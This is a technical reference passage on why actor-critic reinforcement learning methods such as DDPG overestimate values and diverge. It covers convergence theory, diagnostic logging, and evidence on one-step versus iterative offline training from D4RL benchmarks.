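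Researchers even disagree about individual settings, such as reward scale. Earlier work had multiplied rewards by 0.1 to stabilise DDPG, but Islam and colleagues got much higher returns on HalfCheetah without rescaling. Henderson and colleagues found that factors below 0.01 stopped DDPG from learning that task, and that the effect of rescaling varied from task to task.

With OpenAI's code, DDPG had the highest average of four algorithms on HalfCheetah and the lowest on Hopper. Its 95 per cent confidence interval on Hopper ran from 607 to 2,370, while TRPO's ran from 2,854 to 3,076. Henderson and colleagues attribute the difference to the tasks. A hopper falls over easily, so exploration noise can end an episode suddenly, and frequent failures make it hard to learn good value estimates. They also note that an agent can settle for staying upright until the time limit, which earns about 1,000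 points in survival bonuses. Such a policy would score poorly even if the critic valued it correctly.

HalfCheetah, where DDPG does best, also shows how much published comparisons depend on tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested DDPG there with tuned settings over 30 runs. DDPG scored well above the figures reported for it in the original paper on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a related algorithm whose actor samples actions from a learned distribution. In the new runs, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better. However, averaging only the best 5 of 30 seeds for each agent gave results much closer to those in the SAC paper.

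The reproducibility work of Henderson, Islam and their colleagues measured returns, not the critics' errors, so it neither supports nor refutes the error loop. It does show how much scores can differ for reasons unrelated to any particular theory of failure. We can therefore learn very little from a gap of a few hundred points on Hopper between two versions of DDPG, each averaged over five runs.

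### An actor driven to its torque limits

In the one-state model, the actor ended at the edge of its permitted range. Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, recorded something similar in an older actor-critic method, Action-Dependent Heuristic Dynamic Programming (ADHDP). Its critic estimates future cost instead of reward, so the actor moves towards actions with low estimates. Underestimating an action's cost therefore has the same effect as overestimating its reward.

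The task was to steady a simulated spacecraft that has just captured a piece of debris. It starts 20 degrees away from the desired orientation, with no rotation, and the controller can apply at most 0.5 newton-metres of torque. Training lasted 100 episodes of 5,000 steps, each step a hundredth of a second. Liu and colleagues tried four versions of the algorithm:

- the basic version;
- one with a target network for the critic, and with the actor held fixed at first and updated less often afterwards;
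- one that added smaller cost units, a training loss that limits the influence of large errors, and noise on the actions in the critic's targets;
- the same version without the noise.

All four failed. In the last episode the torques were close to their limits and the spacecraft's rotation was out of control.

Liu and colleagues attributed the basic version's failure to unstable critic updates that drove the actor to its torque limits. The critic's Bellman error, the difference between its estimate and its training target, rose quickly, fell slowly and then kept oscillating. The error was small in the states the spacecraft usually visited and very large when the spacecraft was tilted far and rotating fast. The actor's weights moved almost in a straight line, with 97 per cent of their variation in a single direction.

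In the other versions, the target network reduced the fluctuations, and the later additions lowered the error further. The error also declined during training, but the torques still ended near their limits. Liu and colleagues then froze each final critic and calculated how its cost estimate varied with the actor's weights. In the three modified versions, the estimates formed a wedge-shaped valley, steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. The researchers argue that the steep direction carried the actor to its limits, and that the main difficulty was the coupling between the actor and the critic, not critic instability alone.

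The drift to the limits and the critic's poor estimates in unfamiliar states both fit the error loop, but Liu and colleagues compared the critic with its own targets, not with the costs that the spacecraft went on to incur. Their results therefore don't show that the critic underestimated the cost of the saturated torques. The valley is also a two-dimensional slice through a space of thousands of weights.

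The experiment's settings may also have contributed. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a hundred steps per second, a cost one second ahead counts for only 0.6 per cent of its size. One brief torque hardly turns the spacecraft in so short a time, so the correct estimates for different torques lie close together and even a small critic error could reverse the slope. The cost function also does little to discourage large torques. Full torque on all three axes adds 0.075 per step, compared with about 0.6 for the initial tilt. Liu and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty on control effort.

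### What to look for in a training log

Suppose a Hopper run reaches a score of 2,000, then collapses to 300 and stays there. The cause can't be determined from the score alone. Attributing the collapse to the error loop requires a log of the critic's estimates and the true discounted returns, both from the same states and under the same actor. If the loop is responsible, the estimates should rise while the returns fall. For instance, the average estimate might go from 210 to 400 while the true value goes from 200 to 60. If the estimates stay level as the returns fall, the critic may simply be slow to adjust to a worse actor. If both fall together, the critic's estimates have followed the decline, and something else is probably keeping the policy poor.

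Running hundreds of test episodes at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, but extreme errors are visible without them. TD3's best average return on Hopper was 3,564, or about 3.6 points per step over a full episode. At that rate the discounted value is roughly 356, so an average estimate of several thousand from DDPG's critic on this task is almost certainly wrong.

The critic's training error cannot replace this comparison. Because of bootstrapping, the estimates and their targets can be inflated by similar amounts, which keeps the error small. In the spacecraft runs, the critic's error fell in versions where the controller still failed.

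The log should also record the share of torques very close to −1 or 1, and the distance from the actor's choice to the actions stored for similar postures. In the error loop, the actor moves away from the stored actions while the critic's estimates for the actor's new choices rise faster than their true values. Torques at the limit are weak evidence on their own, because a good gait may need full force. They can also persist long after the critic has improved, because DDPG's actor usually ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output between −1 and 1 and flattens out towards both ends. At an output of 0.99, the same signal from the critic changes the action only about 2 per cent as fast as it would at 0.

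If the loop caused the collapse, the actor should drift and the estimates should rise before the returns fall. Fujimoto and colleagues evaluated their agents every 5,000 steps, which is enough for a learning curve but perhaps too infrequent to show this order. With their retuned settings, a target network closes half the gap to the network it copies in about 140 updates if that network stays fixed, so the actor and critic can influence each other many times between evaluations. Recording the estimates for a fixed set of states every few hundred updates takes little computation. Each run should be recorded separately, because an average over ten runs can blur the order of events.

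Even a log with all these signs shows only that the events happened together, so testing the cause takes an intervention. An experimenter can resume training twice from a checkpoint saved before the estimates began to diverge, using the same data both times, once with the actor learning and once with it frozen. If the estimates diverge only when the actor learns, its changes after the checkpoint were necessary for the failure. If they diverge in both cases, the critic can diverge without further changes to the actor. The actor might still have caused the failure before the checkpoint by moving to a policy on which the critic diverges, as it does in the one-state model, so the experimenter should repeat the test from an earlier checkpoint.

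Another check is to train a separate critic to evaluate the same actor from separately collected data, without ever training the actor on its estimates. If the two critics give most actions similar values but the actor's own critic gives much higher values to the actions the actor has chosen, the actor has probably been selecting actions that its critic overrates. Agreement between the critics is harder to interpret. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that paired critics aren't fully independent when they share a replay buffer and use each other's estimates in their targets. Two such critics can overrate the same action, and only a comparison with the true return would reveal the error.

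## What changes when the actor is frozen?

If the error loop needs both networks, a critic that diverges while the actor learns should stabilize when the actor is frozen. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper. They trained critics at three target-network update rates, τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, both for a fixed policy and for one that kept learning from the critic's current estimates. At τ = 1, the target networks match the current ones without delay. At τ = 0.1, a target network would close half the gap to an unchanging current network in about 7 updates, and at τ = 0.01 in about 69.

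With the fixed policy, the estimates converged similarly at all three target-network update rates, although they were more volatile without target networks. With the learning policy, fast-updating target networks led to what Fujimoto and colleagues call "highly divergent behavior". Fast updates therefore made the estimates diverge only when the actor was also learning. They conclude that the divergence came from updating the policy on high-variance estimates, in line with the feedback loop they had proposed.

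This is direct evidence for the loop, but it comes from one task, and the paper's main text gives neither the number of runs nor the source of the fixed policy's data. The plot also shows only the critic's estimates, so some of the rise under a learning policy could reflect real improvement, since a better policy has higher true values. That would hardly explain wild divergence, though.

Changing τ also has more effects when the actor learns than when it is fixed. A fixed actor and its target copy are the same network at any τ, so only the critic's delay changes. When the actor learns, raising τ to 1 removes the actor's delay as well. Another experiment in the same paper tested an actor-critic version of Double DQN, which puts the current actor's action into the target but keeps the slowly updated critic. It overestimated about as much as DDPG on Hopper and Walker2d. Removing the actor's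 delay alone made little difference, which suggests that the critic's delay matters more.

A harder problem is that freezing the actor can also change the training data. A learning actor keeps changing the kind of data that enters the replay buffer, while a frozen actor that collects its own data keeps adding the same kind. The checkpoint test from the previous section would separate the effect of freezing the actor from the effect of the data, because it uses the same data for a learning and a frozen actor. The published comparison also doesn't vary how fast the actor learns, so it can't show how slowly an actor would have to learn to have the same effect as a frozen one.

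### A fixed policy and its own data

Theory predicts stable estimates for a fixed policy in one special case. The critic must be linear, meaning that its estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and training changes only the weights. In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that temporal-difference (TD) learning, the general name for training on bootstrapped targets, converges with probability one for such a critic if the states come from a single endless run of the policy. The estimates may not converge to the true values, because the features may be unable to represent them, but Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also bounded the remaining error.

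The proof is easier to follow if we treat training as a series of complete rounds. Each round computes a target for every state, then finds the weights that best fit those targets. If the measure of distance weights each state by how often the policy visits it, computing the targets shrinks the distance between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous value. If the measure instead weights each state by how often it appears in the data, fitting never increases the distance. When the data come from the policy itself, the two measures are the same, so every round brings the estimates closer to a single solution. When the data come from elsewhere, the measures differ, and fitting can push the estimates apart by more than computing the targets brought them together.

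The one-state model from earlier in this reference shows how much the mixture of data can matter. There the critic is Q(a) = w(1 + a), every true value is 0, and the estimates diverge if the policy is frozen at a = 1 while all the data record a = 0. Now let a fraction p of the training samples record the policy's own action, a = 1. The average change in the weight becomes

dw/dt = η[(1 − p)(2γ − 1) − 4p(1 − γ)]w

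Samples of a = 0 make w grow because their target, 2γw, is larger than their estimate, w. Samples of a = 1 make w shrink because the same target is smaller than their estimate, 2w. With γ = 0.9, the bracket equals 0.8 − 1.2p, so the error dies out if more than two thirds of the samples record the policy's own action. With γ = 0.99, the share must exceed 96 per cent. A network with many weights can fit the two actions separately, so it won't necessarily be this sensitive to the mix of actions. But the example shows that even when the policy is frozen, the data in the buffer can determine whether the error shrinks or grows.

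The standard counterexample for off-policy data comes from *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995). *Baird Counterexample is Solved* (Yao, 2023) recounts that the example was first used to show that TD learning can diverge. Researchers still compare off-policy algorithms on it. Gradient TD algorithms solved the divergence by changing the update rule, but DDPG's critic uses the ordinary rule.

This kind of failure requires bootstrapping. If a linear critic trains on complete returns instead, the targets for a fixed policy don't move, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy explain that the averaged algorithm then converges even when the data weight the states differently from the policy. With bootstrapping, data that weight the states as the policy does guarantee convergence only if the critic is linear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator with which TD learning diverges, but they called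 it somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could fail in the same way. So freezing the actor does not guarantee a stable deep critic, even when the actor supplies all the data.

### When an update moves its own target too far

For a deep critic, the self-excitation criterion of Yue and colleagues takes the place of the linear theory. It starts from the effect of a single update. Let x be a stored state-action pair and x* the next state paired with the policy's action there. The gap between the critic's estimate and its target is

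u = Q(x) − r − γQ(x*)

A small gradient step on x, with learning rate η, changes both estimates. The neural tangent kernel k gives the size of each change:

change in Q(x) = −η k(x, x) u

change in Q(x*) = −η k(x*, x) u

Substituting these into the definition of u gives the gap after the step:

new u = u × [1 + η(γ k(x*, x) − k(x, x))]

The gap grows whenever γ k(x*, x) is larger than k(x, x). For example, suppose k(x, x) is 1 and γ is 0.99. If k(x*, x) is 0.9, the gap shrinks. If k(x*, x) is 1.2, the target moves 1.188 times as far as the estimate, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the gap doubles in about 370 steps.

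For a whole dataset, Yue and colleagues collect these effects in the matrix

A = γG(X*, X) − G(X, X)

Here X lists the stored pairs, X* lists the corresponding next pairs, and each G is a table of kernel values. The entry of A in row i and column j is how much training on transition j changes the gap at transition i. The gaps grow if A has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. In the one-state model, suppose the policy is frozen at a = 1 and the data hold one record of each action. For any discount factor γ above 5/6, the largest eigenvalue is then 6γ − 5, which is positive, so the critic diverges. This agrees with the formula above at p = 1/2.

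The matrix contains no rewards or true values, so the criterion detects instability but not overestimation. A critic can overestimate badly even when the matrix has no positive eigenvalue, in which case training will shrink the gaps.

The actor affects the matrix directly only through X*. The derivation treats the policy's actions as fixed, so the criterion in effect tests whether this critic would diverge on these data if the actor stayed where it is now. As in the one-state model, a critic that would not diverge with a frozen actor can diverge when the actor moves.

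Yue and colleagues tracked the eigenvalue during training on D4RL data, using TD3 with no delay in its targets. The critic's estimates stayed stable until the eigenvalue rose to a large positive value, then inflated. The measurement used a normalised kernel, so growth in the kernel's overall size can't explain the rise. The actor might have caused it by moving to new actions, or the critic by starting to generalise differently. Recomputing the eigenvalue with the new critic and the old actions would help distinguish these causes.

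Yue and colleagues' forecast of the exact step at which a run would break down is weaker evidence about robot control because it came from a toy task. In that task, an agent moves around a plane in eight directions and every reward is zero. They chose it because estimates on D4RL exploded too quickly to capture under plain gradient descent.

They also changed the training on a Walker2d dataset and tracked the eigenvalue and the estimates. Behaviour cloning, which trains the actor to imitate the actions in the data, lowered the eigenvalue. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each hidden layer of the critic, also lowered it and kept the estimates stable without constraining the actor. Weight decay and dropout, two common ways to regularise a network, left both measurements close to those of the unmodified algorithm. These interventions are stronger evidence for the criterion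 than a correlation within one run would be, because changing either the actor's actions or the critic's generalisation had the predicted effect.

A smaller online test by Yue and colleagues complicates the result for the learning policy at τ = 1. When they removed the target networks' delay from SAC on Hopper and Walker, its scores stayed near zero. With layer normalisation added, SAC did as well without the delay as with it. So a learning actor without delayed targets doesn't always fail, and the outcome also depends on how the critic generalises. But SAC differs from DDPG in other ways, and the test compared returns, not value errors.

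### When every evaluation succeeds

Even if the critic always converges when the policy is fixed, the actor and critic may still not converge when they train together, because each change to the policy changes what the critic has to learn.

This happens with SARSA, an on-policy relative of Q-learning. Its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next, usually the highest-rated one and occasionally a random one. With shared weights, SARSA's estimates depend on how often the agent visits each state, and those frequencies can shift abruptly when the highest-rated action changes.

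In an invented example, an agent follows policy A when a weight w is positive and policy B when it is negative. Training under A moves w to −1, and training under B moves it to +1. If the critic trains to completion each time, the agent alternates between A and B forever, even though every evaluation succeeds. If the policy can change after each episode, w hovers around zero while the agent keeps switching. Geoffrey Gordon called this kind of oscillation chattering in a 1996 report.

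*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (Gordon, 2000) proved that SARSA with a linear critic may oscillate but can't diverge. The paper's version of SARSA keeps the policy fixed during each episode, so every update pulls the weights, on average, towards the solution for the current policy. There are finitely many possible policies, so a large enough sphere contains all their solutions. If the weights are far outside it, every policy's updates pull them back. The theorem also requires some random exploration and learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule.

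Gordon notes that Q-learning with a linear critic can diverge even when a fixed policy determines which states it updates. Q-learning differs from SARSA in how well its targets match its data. SARSA evaluates the policy that produced its data, whereas Q-learning's target uses the action the critic rates highest, even if that action isn't in the data. DDPG is closer to Q-learning in this respect. A changing policy is therefore more dangerous when it also moves the targets away from the data.

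Training on data from the current policy doesn't prevent every kind of divergence, though. In the example from Fairbank and Alonso described earlier, training on complete returns diverged under a greedy policy even though the agent's own behaviour supplied the data. Their agent can move by any amount, so it has infinitely many policies, and Gordon's step of enclosing finitely many solutions in one sphere doesn't apply. A robot with continuous torques also has infinitely many policies, although its torques have limits.

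A bounded oscillation can still be severe. *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning* points to counterexamples in which an algorithm swings between the best and worst possible policies, even with unlimited training time and slowly decreasing learning rates. Such an agent would repeatedly lose its skill while the critic's estimates stayed within reasonable limits. Gordon's theorem doesn't rule this out, and he admits that his bound is too loose to give much reason to trust the estimates.

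### How strongly may the policy respond?

Chattering occurs because a tiny change in two estimates can reverse the agent's choice. Perkins and Precup (2002), in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, proved that it stops if the agent's choices change gradually enough as the estimates change.

The example with A and B shows why. Let the agent choose A with probability p = 1/2 + cw, where c sets how strongly it responds to the weight, and suppose that training under this mixture moves w to 1 − 2p. The next round then starts from

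new p = 1/2 + c(1 − 2p)

Each round multiplies p − 1/2 by −2c. With c = 0.25, the distance between p and 1/2 halves every round, and the agent settles on an even mixture. With c = 1, the distance doubles until p reaches its limits, and the agent then alternates between nearly always choosing A and nearly always choosing B.

In the theorem, a rule Γ turns a table of action-values into a policy, and the table's entries come from the critic. The rule must satisfy

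‖Γ(Q₁) − Γ(Q₂)‖ ≤ c‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

for any two tables Q₁ and Q₂, which makes it Lipschitz continuous with constant c. It must also give every action a probability of at least some ε above zero. The task has finitely many states and actions, and under any policy the agent keeps returning to every state without being locked into a fixed cycle. The critic is linear, none of its features is a weighted sum of the others, and SARSA trains it until the weights converge before each change of policy. For every ε there is then some positive c for which the policies converge to a single limit from any starting point.

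The proof first shows that similar policies lead to similar critics. If two policies differ by d, the estimates learned under them differ by at most Kd, where K depends on the task, the features and ε. Under the response rule, the next two policies then differ by at most cKd. If cK is below 1, each round brings any two policies closer together, so repeated rounds lead to the same limit from any starting policy. In the example, K corresponds to 2, so the boundary lies at c = 1/2.

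Perkins and Precup don't give a value for c, because it depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent usually doesn't know. They suggest starting with a guess and lowering it if successive policies fail to move closer together. The condition can't simply be dropped, since they also constructed a case in which a smooth response with too large a constant fails to converge.

A small constant c limits how much the actor can respond to its critic, even when the critic is right. If c is 0.01 and the estimate for one of two actions in a state rises by 10, with everything else unchanged, the probability of choosing that action can rise by at most 0.07. The theorem gives no guarantee about how good the final policy is, and an agent that barely responds to its critic may converge to a poor one.

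Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang) reports that SARSA converges in the long run under a similar smoothness condition, and studies how it behaves with finite data from one trajectory. The critic is still linear, and the data still come from the agent's current behaviour.

None of these convergence results covers DDPG. Its critic is a deep network, its buffer mixes data from many earlier policies, and the algorithm updates the actor long before the critic has converged. Its actor is also deterministic, so it can't give every action a positive probability. Exploration noise doesn't change this, because the critic's targets use the actor's output without the noise.

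The constant c limits how far the policy can move in response to a given change in the estimates, however long the change lasts. A low learning rate for the actor also does not amount to a small c, because a slow actor that follows the same slope for long enough can end up as far away as a fast one. In the one-state model, the slow actor stayed safe only because the critic removed the error before the actor had gone far. Two-timescale theory covers that case, and Fujimoto and colleagues cite it for linear critics when they propose updating the actor less often than the critic.

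## Is the cause missing data or repeated exploitation?

In offline training, experimenters can vary how the actor and critic interact while keeping the data the same. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) does this to separate two explanations for failed runs. One is distribution shift, which would make any critic estimate the current actor's value badly. The other is iterative error exploitation, in which a policy is repeatedly optimised against critics whose errors are correlated because the critics share data or weights. A critic trained from scratch on new data would still suffer from distribution shift, but the actor could not have exploited that critic's errors during training.

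### One step, five steps or continuous alternation

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three ways of training, all with the same starting point. A network first learns to imitate the behaviour policy β, the policy that produced the data. A critic then learns its action-values, Q^β. Its targets use the next action recorded in the dataset, so they never need an estimate for an action that nobody took. After that the methods differ:

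- One-step training improves the policy once against this critic and stops.
- Multi-step training retrains the critic for the improved policy, improves the policy again, and so on. The experiments used five rounds, each with 20,000 actor updates followed by 200,000 critic updates.
- Iterative training is the usual actor-critic method, which switches between the networks all the time. Here it made two critic updates for every actor update.

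The actor gets 100,000 updates in each case, so training length can't explain a difference in scores. Unlike DDPG's actor, it outputs a probability distribution over actions. In the main comparison, it maximises the critic's estimate minus α times the reverse KL divergence. This penalty becomes large when the actor gives high probability to actions that β would almost never take, so a larger α keeps the policy closer to the data.

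On the halfcheetah-medium dataset, the iterative runs often began to learn and then crashed unless α was large enough. One-step training was much less sensitive to α and usually worked best with a smaller value. These learning curves don't identify the cause of the crashes, because a large α both reduces distribution shift and limits how far the actor can exploit an error.

### Errors that act as rewards

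The argument for iterative error exploitation starts from the Bellman error ε(s, a), the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds its own target:

Q̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q̂(s′, a′)] + ε(s, a)

Here Q̂ is the critic's estimate for a policy π, and a′ is an action that π chooses in s′. Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume that ε is the same function for every policy. The formula is then the Bellman equation of a slightly different task, in which the reward is r + ε. Its solution is the expected discounted sum of r + ε along the path that π follows, and this sum splits into two parts:

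Q̂(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + E[ ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + … ]

The critic's estimate is the true value plus the return from a false reward.

This is the sum that Fujimoto and colleagues derived in 2018, with the sign reversed (ε = −δ), so a false reward of 0.1 at every step again adds 10 to the value estimate when γ is 0.99. Their formula describes one critic and one policy, and the residuals could change the next time the policy does. If the residuals stay the same, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues assume, each new policy can collect more of the false reward, just as it would with a real one.

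An invented example with two postures, A and B, shows why the number of steps matters. In A, the agent can stay for a reward of 1 or move to B for no reward. In B, it can stay or return to A, both for no reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The behaviour policy stays 90 per cent of the time in A and returns to A 90 per cent of the time in B. The data therefore contain few examples of staying in B, and the critic wrongly estimates the reward for that action as 2. It makes no other errors.

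The critic for the behaviour policy estimates that staying in A is worth 8.53 and moving to B is worth 6.90. The first improvement, which has no penalty for leaving the data, therefore produces a policy that stays in A. This policy also stays in B, because of the false reward. Since it would remain in B forever once there, the next critic, which evaluates this policy, values B at 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Moving from A to B now appears to be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for staying in A, so the second improvement sends the agent to B.

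| Policy | True value in A | Return from the false reward | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 8.19 | 0.18 | 8.37 |
| After one improvement | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| After two improvements | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The error for staying in B was 2 throughout, but its effect on the estimate for A grew a hundredfold because the behaviour policy seldom stays in B, while the last policy stays there at every step after the first. One-step training can still fail, since an agent that starts in B stays there after just one improvement and earns nothing.

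### Scoring the same policies with a new critic

Suppose we train a new critic on newly collected data for this example, and its error for staying in B is equally likely to be +2 or −2. For the last policy, the estimate in A is either 18 too high or 18 too low, so the average error is zero but the average squared error is 324. For the behaviour policy, the estimate is off by 0.18 in either direction, and the average squared error is about 0.03. Moving away from the data can therefore make estimates much less accurate without making them too high on average. The upward bias appears when the actor has selected actions using the same errors that later enter its evaluation.

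Brandfonbrener and colleagues made this comparison on halfcheetah-medium. They saved policies every 5,000 updates during iterative training. They collected new data by running the imitation of the behaviour policy for 1,000 episodes, which gave a dataset the same size as the original. They then trained a critic from scratch for each saved policy, with a million updates. To estimate true values, they took 1,000 state-action pairs from the original data and ran the saved policy three times from each.

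Distribution shift clearly affected the independent critics. Across 90 policies from runs with different settings and seeds, their squared error tended to be larger for policies further from the behaviour policy, and it generally grew during training. But these critics lacked the upward bias of the critic that had trained the actor.

This result counts against one simple explanation of overestimation, that networks tend to give unfamiliar actions high values regardless of the data. The independent critics had the same architecture and evaluated the same policies, so they should have shown the same bias. Missing data made their errors large, but their estimates were not consistently too high.

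The result is more informative because the actions in the test pairs came from the dataset, so the actor had not selected them for their high estimates. Bootstrapping would produce overestimates for these pairs if the critic overrated the actor's later choices and passed the error back to earlier states. The comparison therefore supports both halves of the error loop, although an estimate can also rise because the network generalises from a neighbouring action.

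The independent critics differed from the training critic in having new data, new starting weights and a fixed policy to evaluate. The training critic had to follow a changing policy, so some of its overestimation could come from lagging behind. Training a new critic from scratch on the original data for each saved policy would help separate these causes. If the upward bias remained, shared data would be enough to cause it. Otherwise, the inherited weights or the lag would be more likely causes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't report such a test, and they show the errors as histograms for one dataset without giving the average bias.

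The assumption that ε is the same for every policy is stricter than the argument requires. A later policy can still exploit an earlier critic's errors if the errors are strongly correlated from one policy to the next. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find such correlation plausible because the errors depend mainly on the data and each critic starts from the weights of the last one. They did not measure the correlation directly, but this should be possible in a simulator. An experimenter could choose a fixed set of state-action pairs, including some that the data hardly cover, compute ε there for the critics of successive policies, and correlate the results.

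### A gridworld with noisy rewards

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a case in which ε is the same for every policy. An agent moves around a 15 × 15 grid with a discount factor of 0.9. Every action in the top right corner earns 1. Actions along the left and bottom walls earn a random reward, drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and variance 1. The agent knows where each move leads and computes values in a table, so it only has to estimate the rewards, which it does from 100 trajectories of 100 steps.

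A few unlucky samples can make one of the 29 wall squares look attractive. An estimate from four samples has a 16 per cent chance of being positive when the true mean is −0.5. With 25 samples the chance is 0.6 per cent. The dataset has 44 steps per square on average, but it has fewer at these walls because the behaviour policy makes the best move a fifth of the time and a random move otherwise, which draws it away from them.

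In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the policy was best after one improvement step. Later steps reused the same reward estimates, so the overestimates persisted and spread across the grid. The critic had no network that could extrapolate and no training that could become unstable. The example shows that repeated exploitation can harm a policy even when every calculation after the reward estimates is exact.

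A small change to the data reversed the result. The researchers replaced the optimal moves, which were a fifth of the data, with moves down and to the left, towards the noisy walls. Multi-step training then did much better than one-step training. The new data gave more accurate estimates of the bad rewards, so there was less error to exploit. But it also made Q^β less useful, because squares on the way to the good corner have little value under a policy that rarely gets there. Since both changed together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

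Missing data and repeated exploitation both contribute in this example. Sparse data create the errors, and repeated optimisation leads the agent to the overestimates. More data can therefore prevent the exploitation, and stopping after one policy improvement can limit it.

### One step against many on the benchmarks

Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three methods on nine D4RL datasets, with ten seeds each. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. For every method and dataset, they tried six values of α in the simulator and kept the best.

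| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| hopper-medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| halfcheetah-random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| walker2d-random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
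| hopper-random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One-step training clearly outperforms multi-step training on all three medium datasets. On hopper-medium, imitation alone scored 49.8. Five rounds of improvement added only about 3 points to that score, whereas a single round added more than 33. Multi-step results also varied widely between runs on some datasets. On walker2d-medium-expert, the standard error of 15.9 implies a standard deviation of about 50 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly while others did well.

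The multi-step results also bear on the actor's speed, which determined whether the one-state model diverged or recovered. Multi-step training gives the critic 200,000 updates between policy changes, yet on the medium datasets it did no better than iterative training, apart from a half-point gain on walker2d-medium. This would be expected if the remaining errors come from the data, since more training on the same data can't supply the missing outcomes. However, the actor made 20,000 updates in each round, so it could still change a lot within a round.

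These scores can't separate the two causes. As *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, one-step methods never evaluate a policy using actions from outside the data distribution. They therefore avoid both distribution shift in the critic's targets and repeated exploitation, and their advantage could come from avoiding either one. The independent critics provide more specific evidence.

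In *You Only Evaluate Once*, Goo and Niekum (2021) had a similar idea and also found that evaluating only the behaviour policy gave competitive scores on part of D4RL. They suggest that alternating between actor and critic may itself make offline training vulnerable. Their more elaborate method penalises high estimates for unfamiliar actions and takes the lowest of several critics' estimates. They added the penalty partly because, in one demonstration, the estimates of a critic trained without it barely depended on the action. So even a single policy improvement step can go wrong if the critic compares actions badly.

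There is some theory in favour of a single cautious step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a lower bound on how much a new policy improves on the behaviour policy. The bound takes the average gain that Q^β predicts and subtracts a penalty:

(2γ/(1 − γ)) × M × D

M is the largest predicted change in value in any state, and D is the average share of probability that the new policy moves from some actions to others. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 198. The predicted gain can't exceed M, so the bound guarantees nothing once D is above about half a per cent. The bound also assumes that Q^β is exact. In practice, the researchers replace the first factor with a tuned setting, so the theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee the benchmark results.

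### How the result has held up

The paper's one-step methods also beat the best iterative scores from earlier publications on most datasets. However, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) points out that some of those earlier scores came from an older version of the datasets, which generally produces lower results. On the newer version, the total scores across nine locomotion datasets are close. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), an iterative method that trains the critic to give low estimates to unfamiliar actions, scores 698.5. One-step training scores 684.6 with an actor that imitates the better actions in the data, and 716.0 with the reverse KL penalty. The difference in dataset versions doesn't affect the comparison in the table above, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three methods with their own code on the same data.

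Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators*, reran the one-step method with the reverse KL penalty, using a different kind of critic and a single α for all datasets. The score fell from 83.3 to 70.3 on hopper-medium and from 55.6 to 47.1 on halfcheetah-medium, but rose from 71.0 to 99.7 on hopper-medium-replay. On walker2d-medium-replay the standard deviation between runs was 28.5, so training with a single policy improvement step can also be unstable. The replication was only partial, because they did not run an iterative version with the same penalty, but it suggests that some of the one-step method's advantage over iterative training depends on the critic and on tuning α for each dataset.

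AntMaze, a group of D4RL tasks in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze, is the clearest counterexample to a general preference for one-step training. The data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good complete routes, so the agent has to join parts of different routes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* reports that one-step training scored 125.3 in total on six AntMaze datasets, while the paper's own method, implicit Q-learning, scored 378.0. Almost all of the one-step total came from the smallest maze, and no one-step score on the four medium and large datasets was above 0.3.

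A toy version of the task in the same paper helps explain the gap. The agent must cross a U-shaped maze to earn a reward of 10, and a quarter of its moves send it to a random place. The data contain one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Q^β measures the expected return if the agent takes one action and then moves mostly at random. Its values fade quickly with distance from the goal, until noise hides the difference between a good move and a bad one. Repeated improvement propagates the reward back along the route, since each new critic evaluates a policy that acts better in later steps.

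Implicit Q-learning gets this benefit without using the actor's choices in the critic's targets. It trains a second network, V(s), to predict the value of the better actions in the dataset for similar states. In the toy maze, underestimating a stored action's value is penalized 19 times as heavily as overestimating it by the same amount, which pushes V towards the value of the best stored actions. The critic's target is r + γV(s′). The method therefore improves its estimates many times but mostly avoids actions for which the false reward ε is likely to be large. Its success suggests that repetition does the most harm when the actor can choose actions that the dataset covers poorly. According to the implicit Q-learning paper, one-step and multi-step scores are hard to compare directly, partly because Brandfonbrener and colleagues used quite different network and batch sizes.

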